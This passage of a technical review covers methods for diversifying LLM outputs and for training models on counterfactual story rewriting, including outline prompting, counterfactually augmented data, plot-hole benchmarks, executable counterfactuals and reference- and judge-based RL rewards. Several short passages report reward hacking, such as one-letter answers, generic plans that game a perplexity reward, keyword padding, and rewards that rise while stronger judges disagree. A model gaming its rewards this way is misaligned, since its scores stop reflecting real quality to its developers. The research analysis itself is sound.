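To vary a model's answers, a prompt can give each one a different starting point. Zhang, Xin and Zhong had models first write 20 short outlines, covering features such as tone, perspective and focus, and then write one response from each outline. In a second version, a program combined keywords that the model had suggested. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on the open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind*. An LLM judge rated variety and quality from 1 to 10.

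| Method | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 2.11 | 7.02 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 2.31 | 6.55 |
| Random string before each answer | 2.21 | 6.70 |
| Outlines written together | 5.58 | 7.45 |
| Outlines from keyword combinations | 5.77 | 7.71 |

Random strings differ from one another, but the differences hardly reach the answers. To measure this, Zhang, Xin and Zhong calculate a transmission score:

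(variety of all answers − variety of answers from the same outline) / variety of the outlines.

Here variety means entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. The score was 0.55 for outlines written together and 0.003 for random strings. Each entropy was estimated per token, and outlines are much shorter than answers, so 0.55 doesn't mean that 55% of the information in an outline reached the answer. The ranking is still informative. In a further experiment that supports it, forcing the outlines to share more features made the answers correspondingly more alike.

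Jang and colleagues saw a similar contrast with open-ended survey questions. Rewording the questions raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats, equivalent to about 2.7 times as many equally likely answers. Changing only details such as spacing and punctuation raised it by 0.01 nats. Telling models what to avoid may not be enough, since *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports little benefit from it across ten models.

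*Lost in the Request* (2026) first asked for one rewritten email at a time, but kept getting the same stock opening. It then asked for six versions at once, assigned each a different framing, and favoured the version whose opening words had occurred least often.

Outlines need more care in counterfactual rewriting. A new tone or narrator would make Ana's endings more varied, but it would also change details that her dislike of piercing does not affect. Better outlines would vary which details each ending keeps, such as the ears or the studio. None of the 2026 tests of these variety methods uses counterfactual rewriting, including those on newer models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

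### Written feedback on a draft

A comment that Ana has no reason to sell her house shows the model what to fix in the Peru ending, whereas a score of 0.65 doesn't. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that a redundant but correct answer and a concise one full of typos could both score 0.8, although they need different revisions. But comments can be too specific. If a reader suggests a bracelet, the model may put a bracelet in every revision and ignore other good solutions.

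Models can write the comments themselves. In their survey of research on written feedback, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that this works poorly when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. If a model contradicts its earlier text by having Ana's baby get pierced ears after all, it may miss the contradiction when it rereads the text. Separately trained critics have improved results on reasoning tasks.

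Outside checks are more reliable than a model's checks of its own work. For example, a coding model can read the error messages from failed tests and revise its program. One system that wrote reflections on its own attempts solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Stories have no such tests, so revising them depends much more on the quality of the comments.

### Moving the gain into the weights

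A developer can make a prompt's benefit last by training a model on the outputs the prompt produces. Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic maths questions with each prompting method and fine-tuned three small models on each set. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions from ordinary prompting, but rose to 34.3% with list prompting and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling. The fine-tuned models kept the benefit without the special prompt, but the experiment measured accuracy in maths, not variety in fiction.

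Luo and colleagues instead train a model to produce each response given the comment that the response received. Afterwards, a user puts a favourable comment in the prompt to ask for a response that would earn it. In the notation used earlier, the ideal result is

π(y | praise) ∝ π0(y) × p(praise | y).

In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat GRPO without turning comments into scores. But like the optimum with a KL penalty, the formula keeps the starting ratio between equally good answers, so rare ones stay rare. Even after training has changed the weights, the method still needs the favourable comment in the prompt.

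## Experiments that turn open rewriting into questions with a checkable answer

No program can tell whether an arbitrary ending fits Ana's story. But suppose someone takes the version in which Ana dislikes piercing and attaches the original ending, in which the studio pierces the baby's ears. They know the result contradicts itself, so a program can mark a model's answer to the question "Does this story contradict itself?" That question has one correct answer even though the story can be written in many ways. Chen and colleagues got the training labels for ENTScore from mismatched pairs of this kind.

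Four designs use the same idea.

| Design | Question with one answer | How the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactually augmented data | Is this review positive or negative? | An editor rewrote it to be one or the other |
| Plot-hole detection | Does this story contradict itself? | Researchers planted the contradiction |
| Executable counterfactuals | What would this program have returned for a different input? | A computer runs the program |
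| Multiple-choice reformulation | Which of these two answers is better? | A dataset records which one was preferred |

The model practises judging or calculating, which are different skills from writing. Only the multiple-choice experiment tested whether training improved the models' writing.

### Editing a text until its label flips

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) gave crowdworkers a task similar to counterfactual rewriting: reverse the verdict of a film review while keeping the review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The workers were paid $0.65 per revision and produced 2,440 pairs of reviews, 1,707 of them for training.

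Two workers revised each review, and they mostly edited different places. Only 25.5% of the positions changed by either worker were changed by both. This overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest, so editors had more ways to reach the same verdict in longer reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise the verdict. The table gives accuracy in per cent for BERT and a Bi-LSTM, an older and smaller type of network.

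| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 3,400, half of them revised | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

A Bi-LSTM trained only on the original reviews did little better than chance on the revised ones. One likely reason showed up in a simpler classifier, which treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Workers had no reason to edit such words, so in the paired data each word appears equally often in good and bad reviews and no longer helps tell them apart.

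The pairs also helped on other kinds of text. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on the mixed set, against 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews. It gained about four points on both Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. However, when BERT was trained to distinguish revised reviews from originals, it was right 77.3% of the time, so the editing left recognisable traces.

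Later results were worse for natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found that training on the edited pairs was no better than training on a similar amount of ordinary data, and that it made models less reliable on some deliberately difficult examples.

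Joshi and He (2021) explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the first sentence says that a lady's two children are eating pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence. Every other word now appears under both labels, so a simple classifier learns to ignore those words, including "two", even though changing "two" to "three" would also have created a contradiction. The same process can therefore make a classifier ignore useful clues as well as misleading ones such as "horror".

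To test this, Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Every training set had 1,400 examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Pairs with words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

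Training on either kind of edit in the table improved accuracy on that kind and lowered it on the other two tests. A third, broader kind, in which editors replaced short phrases, was an exception. Training on it beat training on ordinary data for replaced words (77.1%) and inserted words (76.4%), but not for replaced phrases. The pattern was also weaker for yes/no questions about a passage, where training on replaced words improved accuracy on every type of edit tested.

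Adding more edited data did not solve the problem. On sentence pairs from a different collection, the edited data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. It also strengthened the known shortcut of assuming that a sentence containing "not" is a contradiction. On pairs where that assumption is wrong, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

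Broader edits should help if narrow ones are the problem. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger and looser changes to reviews. In some settings, the model's edits were better training data than the human edits.

TimeTravel's crowdworkers were also told to change as little as possible, so a classifier trained on their rewrites, such as ENTScore, may recognise only the kinds of contradiction they repaired. In all these experiments, the editors do the rewriting and the classifier only outputs a label, so it gets no practice at rewriting.

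### Planting a contradiction in a story

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) use counterfactual rewriting to deliberately produce faulty stories. They look for continuity errors, which are statements that must be false given the rest of the story and a reader's ordinary knowledge. They took short stories from Project Gutenberg and processed them with GPT-4-turbo in step 3 and GPT-4o in the other steps.

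1. Divide the story into three acts.
2. List the facts that the first act establishes, and keep those that matter moderately to the later plot.
3. Pick one fact and rewrite the whole story as if it were false.
4. Join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. Discard the story if either later act is unchanged or if there are more than five changes. Then ask GPT-4o five times whether the changed lines contradict the rest, and keep the story if it says yes at least four times.

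In one story, Old Man Eckert lives alone and never talks about his affairs. When he disappears in the altered version, the neighbours' theories draw on the personal stories he has told them over the years.

At least three people then checked each of the roughly 300 stories that survived these steps, and a majority confirmed the contradiction in about 70% of them. The automatic steps alone would have mislabeled the rest. The final benchmark has 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging about 730 words.

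The table shows percentages. For the stricter score, a reader who calls a story flawed must also point to the error and the passage it contradicts.

| Reader | Flawed or not | Flawed or not, with location |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no error" | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 64 | 58 |
| o1, low reasoning effort | 71 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 |
| People | 76 | 68 |

The human readers were nine undergraduates studying English. They read 50 of the stories and missed 36% of the planted errors. On a second set, with stories averaging 2,700 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56% and the best model, o1, scored 61%. These models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how well current ones would do.

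The labels are not certain, because an old fairy tale can have plot holes of its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported errors in 37 of the unaltered stories, and human annotators agreed with it on 8 of them. Sclar and colleagues excluded such cases from the final scores.

A more serious problem for training is that only the flawed stories contain sentences written by a language model. A model could therefore learn to detect the style of those sentences instead of the contradiction. Sclar and colleagues doubt that the models they tested did this, since those models often flagged unaltered stories too. But they had not been trained on the labels. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) report that reinforcement learning on the labels raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 57% to 89%, and that one variant reached 85% with only about eight tokens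 of reasoning. Eight tokens leave little room for comparing events across a story, so style may explain part of the gain.

Sclar and colleagues also ran their best detector on machine-written stories. It flagged 14% of the original tales, but between 27% and 53% of the modern retellings, depending on which model wrote them. Summaries had a similar problem. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep when his brothers wake him, and he then chases a prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while asleep. The detector makes mistakes, but the same detector checked the originals, so the difference between the rates is better evidence than either rate alone.

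Such a detector could provide a reward for training a model to write, though Sclar and colleagues did not try this. The reward would cover only contradictions. A story in which Ana hears about ear piercing, dislikes the idea and goes to bed contains no contradiction, but it isn't a good rewrite.

### What-if questions with a calculated answer

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the story with a short program or a word problem, so that a computer can work out exactly what would have happened. In one problem, Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each. He gets 14% off the food and pays an unstated service fee for each tray, and the total is $353.88. The problem asks what 11 trays would have cost.

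1. Infer the hidden fact. The food costs 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88, so the fees come to $3.00, or $0.50 per tray.
2. Change the number of trays to 11 and keep the fee the same.
3. Calculate the new total, which is 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78.

The first step, inferring the hidden amount, makes these problems harder than ordinary what-if questions. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of them when the problem stated the amount and 68.6% when it did not. Readers of Ana's story similarly infer that she wants her daughter to wear something pretty and assume she still wants this after the change, which is why the stickers make sense.

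In the programming version, the model sees the code, one input and the resulting output, but not a number that the code also used. Several numbers could have produced that output, so a question can have several valid answers, and the model has to list them all. Requiring a full list is possible because the list is short and a computer can produce it, whereas nobody could list every valid ending for Ana's story.

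Vashishtha and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models on short programs with if-else branches. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models to imitate a larger model's written reasoning rather than human reference texts. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded the models for giving exactly the right set of answers. The table shows what percentage of the time the 7-billion-parameter model did so.

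| Test programs | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer, with more branches | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both worked well on familiar programs, but the benefit of fine-tuning shrank as the programs became less familiar and disappeared for while loops. The larger model imitated in fine-tuning solved 63.1% of the while-loop problems, so its ability was not the obstacle. Reinforcement learning kept more of its advantage, although its score of 8.1% was still poor. The smallest model, however, did better on familiar programs after fine-tuning (44.4%) than after reinforcement learning (20.2%).

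The models had trained only on code, so the word problems tested whether what they learned transferred to ordinary language. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on these problems at all three model sizes, but supervised fine-tuning did not. This is good evidence that the models learned a procedure that doesn't depend on the format of the question. It is much weaker evidence about fiction, because Ravi's bill has a single correct total, while nothing in Ana's story determines whether she chooses stickers or a bracelet.

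### Choosing the better of two answers

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to open-ended requests. They took about 20,000 requests from existing preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and labelled the two answers A and B in random order. The model reasons about the answers and picks one. It receives a reward of 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other.

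Models trained only on these questions began to give very short responses, which is no surprise when a single letter earns full marks. Zhang, Ding and colleagues therefore added a small amount of ordinary training, in which the model writes full answers and a reward model scores them. The combined objective is

share of correct choices + 0.1 × average reward-model score,

where the second part uses only 5% of a separate set of about 20,000 prompts. They compared this with reinforcement learning that used the reward model on the whole of that set. The table shows the results on two creative writing benchmarks.

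| Model | Training | Creative Writing V3 | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 55.6 | 2.5 |
| | Reward model | 69.5 | 4.8 |
| | Multiple choice | 75.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 49.7 | 1.4 |
| | Reward model | 52.5 | 1.3 |
| | Multiple choice | 53.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None | 53.1 | 3.7 |
| | Reward model | 57.7 | 3.8 |
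| | Multiple choice | 57.4 | 6.4 |

Multiple-choice training beat reward-model training in five of the six comparisons, all on tests that required the models to write. The first model averaged 3.29 points higher across seven benchmarks with multiple-choice training than with reward-model training. However, that average combines scores on different scales, and nearly half of the gain comes from AlpacaEval, a test of general chat.

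It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the multiple-choice questions, because Zhang, Ding and colleagues don't include a comparison with a model trained only on the small reward-model part. A little reward-model training might work better than full reward-model training, since heavy use can lead to reward hacking. In one run, full reward-model training lowered the first model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 72.6 to 67.3. They also tried direct preference optimization on the same pairs of answers, which reached only 58.3 on Creative Writing V3. The preference data alone therefore don't explain the result, but that run didn't include the reward-model part. The scores also depend on LLM judges, and no human readers confirmed them.

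Only the letter of the answer is checked. In one example, a model trained only on multiple-choice questions is asked which of two herb tea recipes is better. It argues that the first recipe is more straightforward and better suited to the request, but then answers B. This response earns full marks if B was the preferred answer.

The format has another drawback for tasks with several valid answers, because it always treats one option as wrong. Suppose a dataset records that someone preferred the ending with Ana's stickers to the one with her bracelet. A model that picks the bracelet scores 0, the same score it would get for picking an ending in which the studio pierces the baby's ears.

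## Reinforcement learning that scores against a human text

A human-written text can provide a training score without being paired with a rejected answer. The model writes reasoning or a plan, and a program calculates how much adding this to the prompt raises the probability of the human text. The larger the increase, the higher the score. For Ana's story, a plan to swap the earrings for something that sticks on would make the crowdworker's ending much more probable.

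Like Girard and Piccardi's BARTScore training, this method uses the probability of a human text, but it scores the thinking that comes before the ending rather than the ending itself. It needs no judge or preference data, so any published book could serve as training material.

### Predicting the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used this method to train a model to plan chapters of novels. For each chapter, the model receives:

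- a sketch of the whole book's plot
- a summary of the story so far
- notes on the three main characters
- the text of the previous chapter
- a synopsis of the next chapter, on average 7.4% as long as the chapter itself.

In the synopsis for one chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, Peter tells Carl his son is missing. In the novel, Carl expects a member of staff on the telephone and is surprised to hear Peter himself, whom he has spoken to perhaps twice. The plan should supply this kind of detail.

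A novel could continue in countless ways, so the published chapter would be a poor target without the synopsis. Once the synopsis is given, most of what is left open is how to tell the events. The experiment therefore tests how well a model develops a given plot, not how well it invents one.

The dataset has 30 novels published in 2024 or later, which the models were unlikely to have seen. Twenty-two of them supplied 1,004 chapters for training, and four supplied 181 chapters for testing.

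The method uses two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. One is trained to write plans. The other stays frozen. During training, the frozen copy calculates the probability of the real chapter, and at test time it writes the new chapter from the finished plan. Freezing it prevents the score from rising simply because the scoring model has memorised the books.

### The reward in numbers

Gurung and Lapata measure the effect of a plan with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If x is the story information, a is the plan and y is the real chapter, the improvement in per cent is

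I = [1 − perplexity(y | x, a) / perplexity(y | x)] × 100.

The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from there up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. Suppose that the frozen model has a perplexity of 20 without a plan, and that the planner writes four plans with these made-up results:

| Plan | Perplexity | Improvement | Reward | Reward minus the average of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
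| Detailed and mostly right | 19.5 | 2.5% | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Detailed and half right | 19.7 | 1.5% | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Vague | 19.9 | 0.5% | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Detailed but wrong | 20.1 | −0.5% | 0 | −0.6 |

GRPO then makes the first two plans more likely and the other two less likely. The real runs compared 16 plans at a time.

An improvement of 2% makes each token of the chapter about 2% more probable on average, which multiplies the probability of a typical 2,500-token chapter by about 10²². For small changes, the improvement nearly equals the gain in average log-probability, so this reward works on long texts, unlike the plain probability.

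In early tests, plans from the untrained model made the real chapters slightly harder to predict, with an average improvement of −0.06%. On the test books, the trained planner's plans made the chapters easier to predict, with average improvements ranging from 0.6% for historical fiction to 1.7% for science fiction.

### What creative writers preferred

A better prediction of the published chapter doesn't guarantee a better new chapter, so Gurung and Lapata recruited people who worked in creative writing to compare generated chapters. In each comparison, which took about half an hour, an annotator read the story information and two versions of a chapter, then said which was better on five criteria and overall.

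There were 20 comparisons for each pair of methods, with one annotator per comparison. The published percentages imply these counts for overall preference:

| Comparison | Preferred the first | No preference | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained plan vs. no plan | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Trained plan vs. untrained plan | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Trained plan vs. fine-tuning on chapters | 18 | 0 | 2 |
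| Untrained plan vs. no plan | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning on chapters vs. no plan | 3 | 0 | 17 |

In Gurung and Lapata's main results, the trained plan was preferred to no plan 76.5% of the time and to an untrained plan 64.7% of the time, excluding ties. With ties included in the total, it won 65% and 55% of the 20 comparisons in each test.

Only the comparison with an untrained plan isolates the effect of training, since both versions had a plan. If annotators had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that planning and training together help, but weak evidence that the training itself helps.

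The reward has some further support. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the annotators' preferences. Length doesn't explain the preferences, because chapters from the trained planner were about as long as those written without a plan.

The trained planner beat having no plan by 13 to 3 on creativity and 12 to 3 on language. It won only 9 to 8 on plot, where better plans might have been expected to help most, and lost 7 to 8 on characters. Annotators agreed least on language. When three of them judged the same 20 pairs, chance-corrected agreement was 0.06 for language and 0.21 overall.

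The large win over fine-tuning is weak evidence about imitation in general, because the fine-tuned model had only 22 books to learn from and often repeated itself, even after Gurung and Lapata cut off the worst repetitions. A smaller planner, with 3 billion parameters, beat writing without a plan by only 9 to 8. In early tests, annotators almost always preferred the published chapter to any model's version, so Gurung and Lapata stopped collecting that comparison.

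### Plans that would suit any chapter

In the paper on latent reasoning that also trained a plot-hole detector, Gurung and colleagues report that, as a side effect of this reward, planners drifted into generic writing advice. For a chapter of *The God of the Woods* in which the police are holding a character called Louise, the planner wrote several times that the chapter is important and that readers will be eager to know what happens next.

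Such a plan probably survives training because a remark that would suit any chapter can hardly be wrong and may still make the real chapter slightly more probable. A specific guess makes the real chapter less probable if the author wrote something else.

To remove this advantage, Gurung and colleagues subtract half of the improvement that the same plan brings to a random chapter from another book:

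reward = I(real next chapter) − 0.5 × I(random chapter from another book).

A generic plan that improves the prediction of both chapters by 1% now scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a specific plan that improves the prediction of only the real chapter by 1% scores 1. The original reward would have given both plans the same score. All the plans in a GRPO group are compared against the same random chapter, so none of them benefits from an easier comparison.

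With the new reward, the plan for Louise's chapter has an officer look down on her while she answers with sarcasm and worries about her brother. The ratio of different words to total words in the plans rose from 0.046 to 0.136. These ratios must be calculated over many plans pooled together, because a 100-word plan with a ratio of 0.046 would use only about five different words. The plans repeat themselves less, but the model may still plan the same chapter in much the same way each time.

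Once again, annotators who worked in creative writing ranked the chapters from a trained planner above those from an untrained one. But they did not compare the new reward with the old one, so it is unclear whether more specific plans lead to better chapters.

### Other ways to reward a match

Several groups have developed similar rewards, mostly for questions with short factual or mathematical answers. The rewards differ in what they take from the reference text.

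*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents JEPO, which aims to raise the log-probability of the reference text, taking into account all the reasoning the model might write first. This quantity is hard to train on directly, so JEPO uses a lower bound. The simplest version samples several pieces of reasoning and averages the log-probability of the reference text after each one. In expectation, this average never exceeds the true value. For example, if two equally likely lines of reasoning give the reference text probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the true value is log 0.5 = −0.69, while the average of the logs is −1.20.

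A tighter version, which helps when there are several valid answers, averages the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm. In the earlier example, a model that chose between Ana's stickers and bracelet in its reasoning averaged −2.2, against an optimum of −0.673. With four samples per story, the same model would average about −0.94, and with very many it would approach the optimum. A model can then choose one ending at a time, provided its choices vary as much as people's do. However, the training signal becomes noisier as the number of samples grows.

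*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which rewards a model's reasoning by the plain probability the model then gives the reference answer. If only one string of text is correct, this reward is the same on average as the reward from sampling an answer and checking for an exact match, but it is less noisy.

Both methods also train the model to write the reference answer after its own reasoning. JEPO gives this training full weight whatever the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues object that this could teach a model to write "6" after reasoning that led to 7. VeriFree instead weights this training by the probability of the reference answer, so the model learns little when its reasoning makes that answer unlikely. In fiction, this means the model would learn almost nothing from an excellent human-written ending to which it gave a very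 low probability.

Zhou and colleagues report that one reference answer is enough even when several answers are valid. Their example is 8/5 and 1.6, which are the same number written two ways, whereas Ana's stickers and bracelet are different solutions.

*RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, so a long answer can still get a useful score. However, the average can be high even when the model is unlikely to write the answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 average 0.60, although the model would write that answer less than 1% of the time.

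In JEPO, VeriFree and RLPR, the model in training also supplies the probabilities that determine its reward. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. A human reference text provides some of that evidence, and Gurung and Lapata's frozen copy is another safeguard.

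RLVRR doesn't use probabilities at all. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, turn each reference answer into a checklist:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer must cover.
2. For each point, it picks out keywords from the reference answer. In total, they make up about 15% of the text.
3. It also writes short programs that check features of style, such as length and formatting.
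4. During training, a program finds the longest sequence of keywords that the model's answer and the reference answer share in the same order. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of keywords in whichever answer has more, counting repeats.
5. The reward is the average of this content score and the style score.

The order of the keywords and the penalty for repeats are essential. When Jiang and colleagues scored answers only by the share of keywords present, the model wrote very long answers to include as many as possible, and its average score on five tests fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

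The table gives one main result for each method.

| Method | What earns the reward | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPO | A lower bound on the reference text's log-probability | Mathematical proofs | Reference proofs more probable than after supervised fine-tuning |
| VeriFree | The reference answer's probability | MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam (Qwen3 1.7B) | 46.9%, up from 33.3%, against 47.0% when a model checked the answers |
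| RLPR | The average probability of the reference answer's tokens | Six reasoning tests (Qwen2.5 7B) | Average of 50.0, against 48.8 with a rule-based check |
| RLVRR | Keywords and style | Five tests of following open-ended instructions (Qwen2.5 3B) | Average of 31.1, against 26.7 after supervised fine-tuning on the same number of examples |

The figures for RLPR come from a later comparison by Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*.

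These results show that a reference answer can largely replace a checker on questions with short answers, but they provide much less evidence about writing. JEPO's result on proofs is also nearly circular, since the method trains on a bound on the quantity that the test measures.

RLVRR's result is the only one in the table on open-ended requests. In the same comparison, RLPR averaged 27.5, barely better than fine-tuning, and training with a reward model averaged 28.8. Fine-tuning on ten times as many examples reached 30.5, which was closer to RLVRR's score but still below it. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the reference answers, so these runs tested imitation of another model rather than of people.

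The scores in the table all come from automatic checks or from other models. Only the next-chapter studies had expert readers judge the outcome.

### When a good answer differs from the reference

The main objection to all these rewards is that a good answer can get a low reward because it differs from the one in the reference text. This could happen with Ana's story under RLVRR's content score. Suppose the crowdworker's ending provides one key point with four keywords, in this order: studio, diamond, stickers, earrings.

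| Ending | Keywords matched in order | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on the ears | studio, diamond, stickers, earrings | 1.00 |
| The studio pierces the ears after all | studio, diamond, earrings | 0.75 |
| Bracelet from the studio | studio, diamond | 0.50 |

The invalid ending scores higher than a valid one, for the same reason that overlap metrics reward copying. More reference texts would help if one of them happened to include a bracelet. RLVRR uses three references and takes the best match for each key point, but this raised its average score on the five tests only from 30.7 to 31.1.

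With the likelihood rewards, the objection applies to the plan. A plan to buy a bracelet makes the sticker ending less probable than having no plan would, so it scores below zero on Gurung and Lapata's measure of improvement. In a novel, the synopsis reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A planner would still lose reward for giving Carl's telephone call a better twist than Liz Moore's.

Huang and colleagues argue that methods such as RLPR overfit to the reference answer, and their method, DARL, adds a small, controlled reward for variety. Let r be the average token probability that the model gives to an answer after its own reasoning, and let Δ be r(reference answer) − r(model's own answer), or zero if that is negative. With their default settings, the reward is

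0.99 × r(reference answer) + 0.01 × Δ,

but the second part counts only if Δ is no more than a tenth of r(reference answer). Suppose that r is 0.80 for the reference answer. If the model's own answer has an r of 0.75, then Δ is 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.08, and the answer earns a bonus of 0.0005. If its r is 0.60, Δ is 0.20 and there is no bonus. The idea is that an answer only slightly less probable than the reference answer is likely to be right too, so the model may safely explore it.

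On WritingBench, Qwen2.5 7B scored 70.9 with DARL and 67.5 with RLPR. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.6 with DARL and 53.5 with RLPR. Huang and colleagues list the untrained Llama at 66.3, which would mean that RLPR made its writing worse. But five of the seven scores listed for the untrained Llama are also listed for a Qwen-based model, so the 66.3 may be a copying error.

A critic model with 7 billion parameters gave the WritingBench scores, and no human readers confirmed them. The size of the gain is also surprising, because the bonus is at most about a thousandth of the main reward. Ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the gain. However, Qwen scored higher with each of the three bonus weights tested (68.3 to 70.9) than without a bonus (67.5).

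The evidence that DARL increases variety concerns wording. Huang and colleagues had another model rephrase the reference answers and found that DARL gave these versions a higher probability than RLPR did. The training questions called for reasoning, not creative writing, so a rephrased answer was still the same answer. DARL's bonus does not favour a new idea, such as a bracelet instead of a sticker, over a new wording of the same idea.

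Jiang and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that training against reference answers with their own method, RLVRR, did not reduce variety. They sampled five answers per prompt and measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in wording among a model's own answers, so lower scores mean more variety. Self-BLEU was 24.0 after RLVRR, 23.9 after training with a reward model, and 23.7 for the version of the model that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions. RLVRR's answers were therefore about as varied as those of a conventionally trained model, but this comparison doesn't show how much variety the training removed or added, because RLVRR began from the base model.

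The two findings are compatible. RLPR rewards the probability of every word in the reference answer, while RLVRR's content score depends on about 15% of the words and leaves the model free to choose the rest. But neither Self-BLEU nor DARL's test would detect a model that told the same story every time in different words. Five versions of the sticker ending could have a low Self-BLEU, and DARL's test would count a preference for such versions as variety.

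## Reinforcement learning with judges and rubrics

A judge can give Ana's bracelet ending full credit even if no reference text mentions a bracelet, because it evaluates the ending directly instead of comparing it with a reference. But the reward then depends on the judge's preferences and errors, and a model trained against them for long enough can learn to exploit them. In several 2026 experiments, the training reward kept rising for hundreds of steps while scores from stronger judges stayed flat or fell.

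### Turning a judgement into a reward

The three judge-based scores introduced at the start can treat the same endings differently. An overall rating from 1 to 10 becomes a reward of (rating − 1) / 9, a rubric score is the share of the rubric's total weight that an ending earns, and a win rate is the share of rival endings that an ending beats.

Suppose a judge rates three endings for Ana's story 9, 8 and 2. The rubric has the same invented criteria as before: the ending respects her dislike of piercing (1.0), keeps everything the change does not affect (0.7) and reads smoothly (0.3).

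| Ending | Overall rating | Rubric | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on the ears | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bracelet from the studio | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The studio pierces the ears after all | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The rubric gives both valid endings full marks, so GRPO makes both more likely. In pairwise comparisons, the judge has to pick a winner between them, so their win rates differ. The bracelet ending's win rate then equals the group's average, so GRPO doesn't reinforce it. If the judge chose between the two at random, each would have an average win rate of 0.75. Comparisons can pick up differences too small to show in a rating, but they can also turn a slight preference into a large difference in reward.

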